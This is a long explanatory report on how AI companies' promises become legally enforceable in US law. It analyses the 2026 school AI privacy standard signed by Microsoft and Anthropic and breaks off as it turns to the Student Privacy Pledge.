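# Binding agreements and voluntary commitments as tools for governing AI developers

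## What makes a promise by an AI company legally binding

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make promises about how they will test their models, protect their users and handle the data they collect. In US law these promises take two main forms. A binding agreement is a promise that at least one other party can enforce before a court or an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties agree to use. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that gives nobody a contractual right to performance, though a false statement may still be punished under other law. In autumn 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic signed a standard for AI in schools, and executives of six companies signed an accord at the White House. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but the National Law Review pointed out that it creates no legal requirement. Which form a promise takes depends on ordinary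 contract and consumer law.

If a company that sells a chatbot to schools promises not to train its models on student data, such as pupils' essays, questions and marks, and then trains on them a year later, what anyone can do about it depends on where the promise appeared. It could have been in a post on the company's blog, a joint pledge with its competitors, a contract with a school district, a settlement with a state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer), or a statute.

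### From promise to contract

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and an exchange of value. *Contract Claim* (2021), a Massachusetts model jury instruction, explains each element. Whoever makes the offer must show a willingness to contract, state the essential terms with reasonable certainty and make clear that acceptance will bind both sides. The other side must agree to every essential term, so a buyer who offers $4,000 for a car priced at $5,000 has not made a contract. Each side must also give or promise the other something of value, which lawyers call consideration. This is usually money, but it can also be a promise not to do something, such as train on student data.

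The terms must be definite enough to enforce. California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 302. Contract Formation* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), requires them to be clear enough that the parties could understand what each had to do. A court would find "we will not use student inputs to train any model" much easier to enforce than "we will handle student data responsibly", though a careful district would also want the contract to cover essays from which the company has removed the names. Courts accept some gaps. If the parties left out a deadline, a jury may find that they meant a reasonable time.

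The district's contract meets these conditions because the district pays a fee, and the company supplies the chatbot and makes the promise. The blog post does not, because it lacks an exchange. California courts require the parties to bargain for the benefit given in return for the promise, and the blog's readers have paid nothing for it. Online terms of service fall between the two. In Massachusetts, an online contract requires reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable sign of assent, so a sentence that does not bind the company on its blog may bind it in its terms of service.

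A contract claim based on the blog post has a slim chance, because Massachusetts allows a plaintiff to prove reliance in place of consideration. The plaintiff must show that the company made a promise, that it should reasonably have expected the plaintiff to act on it, and that the plaintiff did so and lost something as a result. A district that turned down a rival product because of the blog post could try this, but it would still need to show a loss.

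### Titles and signatures

Whether a document is legally binding depends little on its heading, and may not depend much on whether every party signed it. In January 1984 the oil company Pennzoil negotiated to buy a large part of Getty Oil. Pennzoil and two shareholders who together held a majority of Getty Oil's stock signed a four-page "Memorandum of Agreement". Getty Oil itself did not sign, but its board voted 15 to 1 for a version at a higher price, and the two sides issued press releases announcing an agreement "in principle", subject to a definitive merger agreement. Within days the Getty side sold to Texaco instead, and Pennzoil sued Texaco for interfering with its contract.

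In *Texaco v. Pennzoil*, the jury found that the Getty side had intended to bind itself to a deal with Pennzoil before Texaco became involved, and put Pennzoil's loss at $7.53 billion. Justice Warren (1987), writing for a Texas appeals court that applied New York law, held that the evidence supported the finding of a binding agreement. He asked whether anyone had expressly reserved the right to stay free until signing, whether one side had begun to perform and the other had accepted it, whether the parties had agreed on all the essential terms, and whether a deal of that size would normally need a signed document. He conceded that the last factor favoured Texaco and found little performance in so short a time, but neither point required the jury to reach the opposite conclusion.

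A case two years later had the opposite result. Empro Manufacturing and Ball-Co, a maker of valve components, had both signed a three-page letter of intent for a $2.4 million purchase. Judge Easterbrook (1989), in *Empro Manufacturing Co., Inc. v. Ball-Co Manufacturing, Inc*, held that the letter did not commit either company to the deal. It twice made the purchase subject to a later definitive agreement, and Empro had also reserved the approval of its own board and shareholders. Easterbrook read the whole letter for what the parties had openly expressed and did not treat the phrase "subject to" as decisive in every case.

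The two courts applied the law of different states and gave different weight to the phrase "subject to", but both looked for outward signs of intent and ignored the parties' private intentions. A lawyer reading an AI company's "memorandum of understanding", or a pledge signed by its chief executive, would likewise look for definite duties, something given by each side, and any sentence that reserves the right to withdraw.

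### Who may sue

The parties to a contract may sue to enforce it, so in the example the school district may sue. The pupils wrote the essays but did not sign the contract. They could still enforce it as third-party beneficiaries if the parties meant it to benefit them.

California's version has three parts, all of which a claimant must satisfy. *CACI No. 301. Third-Party Beneficiary* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), following a 2019 decision of the state's supreme court, lists them as follows: the claimant would in fact benefit from the contract, a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and a suit by the claimant would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The contract need not name the claimant, who can qualify by belonging to a class of people the parties meant it to benefit. Students could probably satisfy the first two parts,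 since it is hard to see whom else a ban on training with their data would protect.

The third part is less certain. After the Raiders football team moved to Las Vegas, the city of Oakland sued as a beneficiary of the National Football League's relocation policy. The law firm Severson & Werson reports that the city showed both that it benefited from the policy and that one purpose of the policy was to benefit cities with teams. The appeals court still upheld the dismissal of every claim, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Should Contracts Abjure Any Unstated Motivating Purposes?* (2022). A district that wants its students to be able to sue would do well to say so in the contract, though a company that wants to prevent such suits will ask for a sentence ruling them out.

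Regulators and attorneys general form another group of enforcers. They act under consumer law and need no contract at all.

### Remedies, and the price of a privacy breach

A remedy is what the injured party can obtain after a breach. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money, which presents a problem for the district even if it proves everything else. Under the Massachusetts instruction, jurors work out what the plaintiff would have gained had the defendant kept its word. The district received a working chatbot at the agreed price, and although a model was trained on its pupils' essays, the training itself did not reduce the district's budget. Jurors may not award damages for emotional distress, to punish the company, or on the basis of a guess. They may rely on thin evidence if it supports a reasonable estimate, and the district could offer evidence of the cost of notifying families or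 the extra it paid for a product with a no-training promise. Those sums may be trivial compared with the data's value to the company, but the company's gain is not part of this calculation.

Safety promises raise a similar problem. If a company skips a test it promised to run and no harm results, the customer has lost very little that a jury could value in money. If harm does result, much of it may fall on people who aren't parties to the contract.

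For these reasons, the other remedies matter more in this field than in a dispute over a late delivery. A customer can end the contract after a material breach, meaning a serious failure to perform. After a minor breach, the customer can claim damages but must keep performing its own side. Many contracts add a cure period, the time a party has to repair a breach before the other may act on it. It may be unclear what repair involves once a model has been trained on the essays, so a district should ask in advance whether it means deleting the files or retraining the model. A court can also order a party to do or stop doing something if money would not be an adequate remedy. Finally, the parties can agree in advance on a sum to be paid for a breach, such as a fixed amount for each student record misused, which spares the district most of the argument about proving harm. US courts generally enforce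 such a clause if the sum was a reasonable forecast of the harm and refuse if it was a penalty.

### How deceptive-practices law reaches a voluntary commitment

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, which the FTC (2016) later restated, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide. If a practice is directed mainly at one group, the FTC judges it from that group's point of view. The practices it has treated as deceptive include failure to perform promised services.

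The regulator has to show that the company told people something misleading that mattered to them, but does not have to show consideration. In January 2024 FTC staff applied this standard to companies that host AI models for business customers. They wrote that a promise not to train on customer data counts whether it appears in the terms of service, in promotional material or on an online marketplace. Leaving something out can also count. The staff cited an action against a company that claimed to leave facial recognition off until users turned it on, but did not mention that this was true only in some places.

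The same post describes a remedy that contract plaintiffs rarely get. The FTC has made companies delete unlawfully obtained data and the models and algorithms built with it. The staff cited a 2023 case against Amazon over children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. For pupils whose essays were used to train a model, deletion would come closer to undoing the wrong than paying damages to their school district.

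Joint pledges fall under the same rule. After seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce them. Its best evidence was a line of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring European data to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but lying about compliance was still deceptive. States have nearly identical powers under their own consumer protection laws.

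Vague wording makes a promise harder to enforce. Kelley Drye concedes that verbs such as "prioritizing" gave the 2023 signatories flexibility in how they met their commitments. It helps that the FTC considers the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, but "we prioritise student privacy" still contains little that a regulator could prove false. Most of the FTC's privacy cases have also ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to decide how far the FTC's legal theory extends.

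A company can also withdraw its promise for data it has not yet collected, since the FTC's objection has been to retroactive changes. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reported that FTC officials warned in February 2024 that a business cannot collect data under one set of privacy commitments and then unilaterally abandon them. The warning covered quiet, retroactive amendments to terms of service, according to Fox Rothschild's *AI, the FTC and Consumer Facing Applications* (2024). On that reasoning, a company that clearly announces in June that it will train on chats from September onwards has not deceived anyone about those chats, though the old promise still covers chats from before September.

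Enforcement also depends on the regulator's discretion. *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced* notes that private litigants cannot enforce the FTC Act, so an angry parent can complain to the agency but cannot sue under Section 5. Under the statute reproduced in Open Casebook's *The Federal Trade Commission*, the Commission issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law and considers a proceeding in the public interest. The agency's priorities change with its leadership. Its earlier AI initiatives dealt largely with false claims about what AI products could do, whereas a policy statement it proposed in July 2026 under Chairman Andrew Ferguson concerns AI systems that steer their answers towards undisclosed objectives, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*.

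Enforcers can also use their discretion to act against the companies. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. It has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the subpoenas cover marketing material and content about privacy policies. The day before the Engadget report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

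A voluntary commitment may also gain some legal force through negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that practices that begin as commitments can become industry best practice, and that injured people can then hold a company to that standard. This helps only people who have suffered an injury that the law recognises, so it is better suited to accidents than to cases such as a misused essay.

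### The same promise in a settlement or a statute

In a settlement with an attorney general, the state gives up a claim in exchange for the company's promises, and California courts accept the compromise of a good-faith dispute as the consideration a contract requires. If a judge enters the settlement as an order, a breach can also be contempt of court. FTC orders show how much an order can increase the penalty for a broken promise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority*, the agency's $5 billion penalty against Facebook was for violating an earlier order. The ordinary maximum was $46,517 per violation in 2022, so the total can grow quickly if each student counts as a separate violation.

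A statute applies whether or not the company promised anything, and the company cannot withdraw from it. The closest federal example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers data that online services collect from children under 13. The FTC can write detailed regulations under the Act and seek civil penalties for a first violation. But a statute protects only the people and data its definitions cover, so this one does not protect a sixteen-year-old's essays.

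| Where the promise stood | Who can act | What they can obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | FTC, state attorneys general | Order to stop, deletion of data and models | Company can withdraw it openly for future data |
| Joint pledge | FTC, state attorneys general | The same | Wording tends to be looser |
| School district's contract | The district, perhaps its students | Termination, damages, court order, any sum fixed in advance | Loss is hard to prove, and other districts gain nothing |
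| Settlement with an attorney general | The attorney general | Enforcement in court, contempt if a judge has entered it as an order | Depends on one office's will to act |
| Statute | Whoever the statute names | Whatever the statute provides, often civil penalties | Gaps in its definitions |

### Third-party audits

Every enforcer in the table first has to find out that the company broke its promise. Training happens on the company's own machines, and a teacher who uses the chatbot sees no trace of it. This difficulty has led to interest in third-party audits, in which an outside body checks a company's conduct against stated criteria.

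Audits differ most in what the auditor checks. One auditor might confirm that the company has a written policy against training on student data. Another might test whether the software meant to filter out student records works, or search the training sets for a sample of those records. The company in the example could pass the first audit in good faith while its engineers were loading the essays.

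It also matters who chooses the auditor and who pays. An auditor the company hires can do serious work, as the National Law Review acknowledges in its discussion of the White House accord, but unlike one a public agency appoints, it risks losing the company's contract if it finds too many problems.

The value of an audit to a school district depends on who sees the result. A report that goes only to the company's board may lead the board to fix the problem, but it gives the district no evidence for a claim. The district can bargain for a copy. If the company keeps the report private but tells its customers that it passed, the FTC can act on that announcement if it was misleading, as it can with any other public statement.

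## The school AI standard signed by Microsoft and Anthropic

On 7 September 2026 Microsoft signed a contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training centre in New York City. The contract forbids Microsoft to train AI models on the work of pupils or teachers, much like the promise in the school district example. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest US teachers' union, had founded the Academy the year before with money from AI companies. On 9 September the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), joined Microsoft in announcing the contract as a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard". They hoped other companies would sign it too, and on 9 November they announced that Anthropic had.

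The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) has most of the features that courts look for in a binding agreement. It sets definite duties, representatives of both sides signed it, and each side gives something, since the Academy lets a company that complies advertise that it meets the standard. But school districts are not parties to the agreement, and a district gets the protections only by adding them to its own contract with the company. The agreement is therefore partly a contract and partly a template for other contracts.

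### The negotiation and the Academy's funders

Microsoft and Anthropic do not employ schoolteachers, so the AFT could not require them to bargain. Pressian's *미교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문*, a Korean opinion piece, points out that for the same reason labour law does not protect the resulting standard as a collective agreement. The union's leverage probably came from growing doubts about AI among the companies' customers. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a moratorium on AI in schools. At the start of the school year, New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, halted student use of AI for a year while they audited their technology contracts.

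The AFT published guidelines for classroom technology in 2024. In a May 2026 speech, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a privacy standard that schools could enforce. According to the AFT, she also proposed banning student-facing AI from elementary schools and companion chatbots for anyone under 16. That month she told Education Week (2026) that the companies were slow to accept the Academy's terms because they would have to change their products.

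Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund the Academy through a five-year, $23 million partnership with the AFT. This is a conflict of interest, because the Academy is supposed to hold the same companies to the standard. Weingarten said in May that they had "kept their promises" to stay out of the Academy's training curriculum. She has an interest in saying so, but the companies were slow to sign the standard, which supports her somewhat, since they would have had little reason to delay signing a text they had dictated.

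The conflict matters more after a company has signed, because the Academy then decides whether to allege a breach, whether to accept the company's repairs and whether to expel it. Expelling Microsoft would mean a public dispute with a funder. The funding should last until mid-2030, well beyond the contract's first two-year term. A company that signs must also defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or user sues them over the company's product, and pay any damages the court awards. The Academy may still enforce the contract strictly, but a district would be wise to secure its own rights.

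Some critics objected to the relationship before anyone had signed. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its chatbot for school staff, Weingarten said the union was working with the company on a "Gold Standard" for privacy. A commentary on the National Education Policy Center's website mocked her for this and complained that Anthropic was asking teachers to upload photographs of their staff IDs and encouraging them to upload student rosters, attendance records and diagnostic data.

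### The ten principles

A signatory must follow all ten principles in every covered product it supplies to a customer that has opted in. The table lists the main duties in Microsoft's contract and the most important limit on each.

| Principle | Main duties of the company | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | Keep student and teacher data out of the training of any AI model | Exception for safety and security |
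| 2. Data minimisation | Collect only what the product strictly needs, with no keystroke logging, biometrics or long-term profiling | The district can approve these practices in writing |
| 3. Customer ownership | Never sell the data or use it for advertising, and let the district export and delete it | Deletion may take 180 days |
| 4. Human oversight | Allow human review of AI decisions, explain how products work, and offer no features that simulate friendship | Several bans on what teachers may do depend on the Academy's training |
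| 5. Accountability | Hold outside certifications and report data breaches within 72 hours | No fixed number of days for repairing a violation |
| 6. Security | Encrypt data, restrict staff access and pay attention to outside reports of flaws | The Academy sees test results on request, in confidence |
| 7. Transparency for families | Publish a plain-language guide and answers to common questions within 90 days | Families and districts cannot enforce this duty |
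| 8. Equity and accessibility | Build in accessibility features and fund an independent study within 12 months | Only the Academy can enforce the study |
| 9. New features and exit | Give notice of important new features, let the district switch them off, and export data free of charge | The district's existing agreement governs how notice reaches it |
| 10. Duties after the contract | Keep the bans on training and sale for ever | The duty to report later data breaches may end after two years |

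The standard bans tracking students unless a district approves it in writing, although the AFT announced that students "can never be tracked". Microsoft also obtained an exemption from Principle 2's prohibitions for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practise public speaking. These tools may process only the data they need for coaching.

The rules on human oversight also depend heavily on the schools. The contract lists automated grading without human review, automated discipline and automated placement in classes as prohibited uses, but the Academy is the party that agrees to act on the list, by teaching educators to avoid those uses. The company must make human review possible, but it doesn't have to make its software refuse to grade an essay that no teacher will check. It must keep student features off by default if they take actions with consequences outside its own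 systems, such as making a purchase.

The standard is inconsistent about how long a company must report data breaches after a contract ends. Under Principle 9 the duty lasts as long as the company or its subcontractors hold the data, but under Principle 10 it ends after two years, or earlier if the company no longer holds any. Press summaries described the duty as permanent, which neither principle quite supports. A school district could resolve the inconsistency by copying only Principle 9's longer period into its own agreement.

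### The training ban and its exceptions

The ban in Principle 1 is much more precise than the usual promise to handle data responsibly. It forbids using prompts, answers, uploaded files and records of behaviour to train, fine-tune, update or benchmark any AI model. The company also may not use the data to generate artificial training examples, and it may not train on data it collected before signing. The ban still applies if pupils' names are removed, and it continues after the contract ends.

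The exception allows a company to process school data to detect or prevent harm, such as self-harm, grooming, threats of violence and attacks on the product's security. The company may use the data to improve a specific safety tool, such as a classifier that recognises messages about suicide, but not to improve a general-purpose model. It must use as little data as it reasonably can and delete it, or remove identifying details, when the safety purpose no longer requires it. If anyone questions the processing, the company must show that it met these conditions.

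This exception could be hard to police because the contract permits a company to build a safety function into a larger model with other uses. If the safety function shares parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) with the rest of the model, training on flagged messages may also change how the model answers ordinary questions. The contract still forbids general improvement in that case, but an outsider would need detailed training records to tell whether the company had improved only the safety function.

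Telemetry, the technical data that a product generates while people use it, has looser rules. The contract excludes it from the protected data if the company has de-identified it, so that nobody could reasonably link it to a student or teacher. The company may then use it to fix faults, plan capacity and "make product improvements". It may not use telemetry for advertising, profiling, inferring behaviour or training generative models, which produce text, images and similar output. The training ban is narrower than the one in Principle 1, which covers every AI model. On a literal reading, a company could use telemetry to train a model that predicts server faults.

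Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, questioned whether de-identification works. In her hypothetical example, an AI tool could identify a child by combining a teacher's notes on reading support for dyslexic pupils, an essay about a family quarrel on holiday in Maine, and another teacher's request for help with a letter to the child, whose parents had decided to divorce after the same holiday. Sparks reported that researchers had re-identified people from other kinds of anonymised data, but that no study had used student data.

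Her example involves essays and teachers' notes, which are protected data and very different from an error log. It becomes relevant if a company removes names from such material and then treats it as telemetry. Principle 1 states that de-identification "is not a loophole", but a line beneath it allows de-identified data to become telemetry, so there is some room for dispute. A district could address this in its own contract by limiting telemetry to technical records and excluding anything a student or teacher wrote.

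### General-purpose products, and Anthropic's version

The standard covers generative AI products that are "primarily designed and marketed" for education and that people log in to under an agreement between the school and the company. It excludes general-purpose products for office work, communication, search and cloud computing, even if a school licenses them. Mondaq's *New AI Safety Standard Relevant To Canadian School Boards* (2026), a legal commentary, warns that Microsoft might therefore argue that ordinary Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its general AI assistants, fall outside the standard. If they do, the standard would protect a pupil's essay in one Microsoft product but not in another. A district should ask Microsoft for a list of covered products before relying on the terms.

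Anthropic signed a separate copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). It has the same preamble, two-year term and definitions as Microsoft's contract, including the definitions of telemetry and general-purpose products, and its training ban opens the same way. Both versions give the company 90 days to make the terms available to districts.

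The later clauses of the two agreements also seem similar. Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement as mirroring Microsoft's. According to Pressian, it provides for termination, damages and injunctions, and lets the unions remove Anthropic from the standard and say so publicly after a serious breach. Schools also get the same control over new features as under Microsoft's agreement and can export their data in ordinary file formats. Microsoft's certification dates and its exemption for the public-speaking tools concern its own products, so Anthropic's terms on these points may differ.

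Microsoft's contract forbids the use of school data for research, but Education Week reported that Anthropic's training ban has exceptions for certain research data and for safety. The heading of Principle 1 in Anthropic's contract refers to only "One Narrow Safety Exception". Either the newspaper's summary was imprecise or that exception allows some research use. A district negotiating with Anthropic could settle the matter by adding a clause stating that research does not justify training.

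The larger difference is in the products the agreements cover. Anthropic's covers Claude for Teachers, which has no tools for students, so it protects pupils mainly when teachers upload their work, which can happen often. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in August that a teacher who uploads student work may violate the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on school records, unless the district has approved it. The agreement also may not cover education tools that other companies build with Claude.

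Teachers can use Claude for Teachers through their district or through individual accounts, which Anthropic offers free until 30 July 2028. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, the terms and privacy agreement for the district version are with the school or district. An individual account has no such agreement, so under the contract's wording it appears to fall outside the standard. If the district later joins, Anthropic moves teachers who registered with a district email address into the district's account.

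### Who can end the agreement, and when

Microsoft's contract has a two-year term that ends in September 2028 unless both sides renew it in writing. But another clause lets the company leave at any time with 60 days' notice, without giving a reason. The same clause ties the length of the agreement to "the applicable service agreement", which is hard to reconcile with a fixed two-year term.

If Microsoft withdrew, the bans on training with school data and selling it would continue indefinitely. A district that had already added the terms to its own contract could rely on that contract until it ended. Districts that had planned to adopt the terms later would lose the most, because Microsoft would no longer be bound by its promise to the Academy to offer them.

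The Academy can end a company's participation only after a material breach that the company has failed to cure. The contract refers to the cure period "set forth in Principle 5", but Principle 5 sets no number of days. It allows a reasonable period, given the complexity of the problem, the risk and the time needed to fix it.

### What the auditors check

The agreement's "Third-Party Audits" clause requires a company to hold, or be working towards, a set of general certifications, none of which tests compliance with the ten principles. This is narrower than the AFT's description of the agreement as requiring third-party audits for compliance, reported by the Associated Press in Education Week. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the agreement needed to "have teeth", including provisions on audits.

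The first is SOC 2 Type II, an outside accountant's report on whether a company's security and related controls worked over a period of months. The company must renew this report every year and also hold certificates under three international standards: ISO 27001 for information security, ISO 27701 for privacy management, and ISO 42001 or an equivalent for managing AI systems. If a school customer or a particular use requires it, the company must also have FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security authorisation.

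Microsoft did not hold all of these certificates when it signed. It listed ISO 27001 and 27701 certificates for Microsoft 365, valid until July 2027. For ISO 42001, the only one of the standards written for AI, it set a target of 31 December 2027, almost sixteen months into a two-year term. The contract allows this if the company is pursuing the certificate and states a target date. Microsoft could therefore comply with the audit clause for most of the first term without any outside certification of how it manages AI.

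Its SOC 2 entry was also slightly out of date. Microsoft had renewed the report on 30 September 2025 and listed a bridge letter, in which a company vouches for its controls between audits, but the letter ran only through August 2026. The next annual renewal was due within weeks of the signing, so the gap may have been only in the paperwork, but the Academy could have asked Microsoft to fill it before signing.

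The clause does not specify who chooses or pays the auditors. Since the company has to obtain the certificates, it will presumably do both. The rules are stricter for the equity study, which examines how well AI products serve different groups of pupils. The company pays for the study, but the Academy or an independent academic institution selects the researchers, who control the methods and the publication. The negotiators evidently knew how to limit a company's influence over work it funds, but they did not apply these safeguards to audits of the training ban.

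The company must give the Academy its current audit reports on request and confirm the status of its certifications each year. It must also have an independent firm try to break into its systems every year, and the Academy should receive a summary of the findings within 30 days of each test. The company must keep a public web page, updated every quarter, that lists its certifications, recent audit summaries and known security incidents affecting education customers. Districts have no express right to the full audit reports.

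These checks might not reveal that a company had trained on pupils' essays. The closest thing to a check on the training ban is an annual statement, supplied only on request, in which a senior officer confirms that no prohibited training took place and that nothing learned from school data passed from safety systems into other products. This is the company's own assurance, and no outside auditor has to search the training data for school records. A false statement exposes the company to a claim for breach and perhaps to action by a regulator. The Academy may also review records of how the company used the safety exception, subject to confidentiality and legal privilege.

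### How a district adopts the terms

A district can request the protections at any time. According to Microsoft's fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, any US district could add them to a new or existing agreement from 1 November 2026, without renegotiating or renewing it. This was earlier than Microsoft had promised the Academy, which was within 90 days of signing, or by 6 December. The company can put the protections in the district's data privacy agreement, licence or an addendum, and may change the wording if the new wording protects the district at least as well.

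Anthropic may need longer. The file name of its signed contract contains the date 22 October. If it was signed that day, the 90 days end on 20 January 2027. Anthropic could add the terms to its existing *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), which had applied to public schools and districts since 28 August. Both companies must then "work diligently" on each request, but the contract sets no deadline for finishing changes to a district's agreement.

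News reports disagreed on whether districts have to act to get the standard's protections. Several said the standard would apply to Microsoft's existing school contracts from 1 November, and Education Week wrote in November that districts would need to opt in only for future contracts. But the contract applies the ten principles to customers that have "opted in", and Microsoft's fact sheet describes protections that districts "can add". K-12 Dive's reporting matched these documents. A district that does nothing should assume it does not have the terms.

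It is unclear how many districts have asked for the terms. Microsoft's fact sheet does not give a number, and neither does Education Week's article on the Anthropic agreement, published nine days after Microsoft's terms became available. The AFT (2026) announced that the Anthropic agreement makes the standards enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools". This could mean schools whose districts have adopted the terms or schools that could adopt them, and only the first would show that the standard is in use.

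### From a breach to a remedy

Suppose a signatory trains a general-purpose model on essays from its school product. The contract requires the company to report a data breach within 72 hours, but defines a breach as data being accessed, disclosed, altered or destroyed without authorisation. That definition fits a hack better than an engineer's misuse of data the company already holds, so the violation is more likely to come to light through the annual statement, a whistleblower or records of who opened the data. The company must keep those records for at least 180 days, and the training could finish long before then.

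If the Academy learns of a breach, it must first discuss corrective measures with the company in good faith. The company gets a reasonable time to repair the breach, and the Academy may not expel it merely because the repair is unfinished, as long as the company is working on it diligently. If they disagree about whether there was a breach or whether the repair is good enough, senior representatives of both sides must meet. The Academy or the AFT may revoke the company's participation only after these steps.

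Revocation would somewhat damage the company's public image, because it would have to stop claiming to meet the standard and report the termination on its public web page. The Academy could also announce its decision, normally after giving the company five business days to comment on the wording. The Academy may also claim damages, but it would need to show its own loss. As a teacher-training centre, it would lose little if a company trained a model on essays from schools the Academy doesn't run.

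If the harm is continuing, the Academy can ask a court to order a stop to prohibited training without waiting for these steps. The AFT can do the same, as can a district under its own agreement. This is probably the most useful remedy in the contract, but someone has to discover the training while it is still happening. The contract does not require the company to delete a model it has already trained on the essays.

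A district that opted in can act under its own agreement without the Academy's consent. It can end the contract if the company fails to fix a material breach, and it can claim damages. Revocation by the Academy would not affect these rights. But the district has only the remedies "available under its agreement", so a cap on liability in its old contract might still apply. Loss is usually hard to prove, and harder still with Claude for Teachers, because a district that pays nothing for it cannot claim that it overpaid.

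The same conduct may not violate the standard if the district did not opt in, because the ten principles apply only to customers that did. The district would have to rely on its existing contract and on state or federal law. It could still opt in afterwards, and the company would then have to keep the district's older data out of any further training. A regulator might also ask whether the company's announcements led districts to believe they already had the protections.

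A parent would normally start with the school. Microsoft processes most school data on the district's instructions, and in that role it must help the district answer families' questions but does not have to deal with each family directly. Parents of younger pupils can ask through the district to see or erase what a product has kept in memory about their child. A parent can also complain to a state attorney general or the FTC.

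A suit on a pupil's behalf would be harder. The preamble says the agreement exists because "children come first", which would help a pupil who claimed to be a third-party beneficiary of a district's amended contract. The contract also bars outsiders from enforcing only the promises about the family guides and the equity study, so a lawyer could argue that outsiders may enforce the others. But the clause on districts gives the customer the right to enforce and does not mention pupils.

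### Objections and replies

Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, applauded the unions, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. But its executive director, Josh Golin, told the Associated Press that the agreement avoids the question of whether AI belongs in classrooms and at what age. He worried that schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to use the product. A district could easily make this mistake, because the standard describes itself as a "seal of excellence" but requires no evidence that a product helps children learn.

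The unions have not claimed the contract settles this question. Weingarten had called for limits on AI in the early grades before the deal, and UFT president Michael Mulgrew continued to support New York City's ban on student use after it. He wanted teachers with AI training to examine the materials before the city considered lifting the ban. Smith acknowledged the debate over when schools should use AI and said Microsoft's role was to provide it in a form people could trust. In New York, the ban exists alongside the standard and addresses Golin's concern, but a district elsewhere can adopt the standard and still give six-year-olds AI.

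Golin also argued that the standards will work only if all AI companies sign, especially the largest, and noted that schools use thousands of AI products from smaller firms. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was more positive. She said a district's ability to secure privacy protections has until now often depended on its financial clout, and a common standard relieves some of that pressure. She thought Microsoft's commitments went beyond what the law requires, but said that until other companies sign, the agreement mostly shows how hard it is to set standards without legislation.

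The AFT also wants legislation. Weingarten promised to "keep fighting" for state and federal rules, and Mulgrew said in November that the federal government would ideally step in. They defend the contract on the grounds that it exists now and that anything schools cannot enforce is "simply a wish list". Laird's point about small districts is probably the best argument for their approach. A rural district that could never have negotiated these terms with Microsoft can now ask for them, although it may not have a lawyer to check which products the terms cover.

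### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had not signed when Education Week reported on the Anthropic agreement in November, but it was still negotiating with the AFT. In September, OpenAI had called Microsoft's agreement an "important milestone" and said it looked forward to "finalizing our own agreement". The contract Microsoft signed names an OpenAI service as an example of a product that does not store prompts and answers. Neither OpenAI nor the AFT has publicly explained what remains unsettled.

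Google matters more to most schools than Microsoft or Anthropic does. The Associated Press called it the dominant provider of education technology in the US, and Google reports that 150 million teachers and students use its Classroom software worldwide. In August, Google made its Gemini chatbot available in Classroom to many students whose schools allowed access. Weingarten contacted Google before the September announcement, hoping it would sign. Google did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether it would offer similar protections.

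As of November, the AFT had no agreement with Google or Meta, though Google had not publicly rejected the standard. Education Week also reported that Google told schools that month to accept student use of AI if they wanted to keep using Google Search and its document tools. If that is accurate, a school that depends on those tools has little power on its own to insist on the AFT's terms.

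## The Student Privacy Pledge and the shared school data contract

Google also declined to join an earlier privacy standard for schools, the Student Privacy Pledge, but changed its mind after about three months. The pledge was a voluntary list of public promises about student data that education technology companies could sign between October 2014 and April 2025. A second attempt at a common standard, the National Data Privacy Agreement, is a model for a binding contract between a school district and a vendor, which other districts can adopt. Both set one list of privacy rules for many companies.

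### The pledge's terms and growth

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, announced the pledge on 7 October 2014 with 14 signatories, including Microsoft. According to the FPF's *K-12 Student Privacy Pledge Announced* (2014), the two groups drafted it with guidance from vendors and educators' organisations after two members of Congress convened a meeting on the subject.

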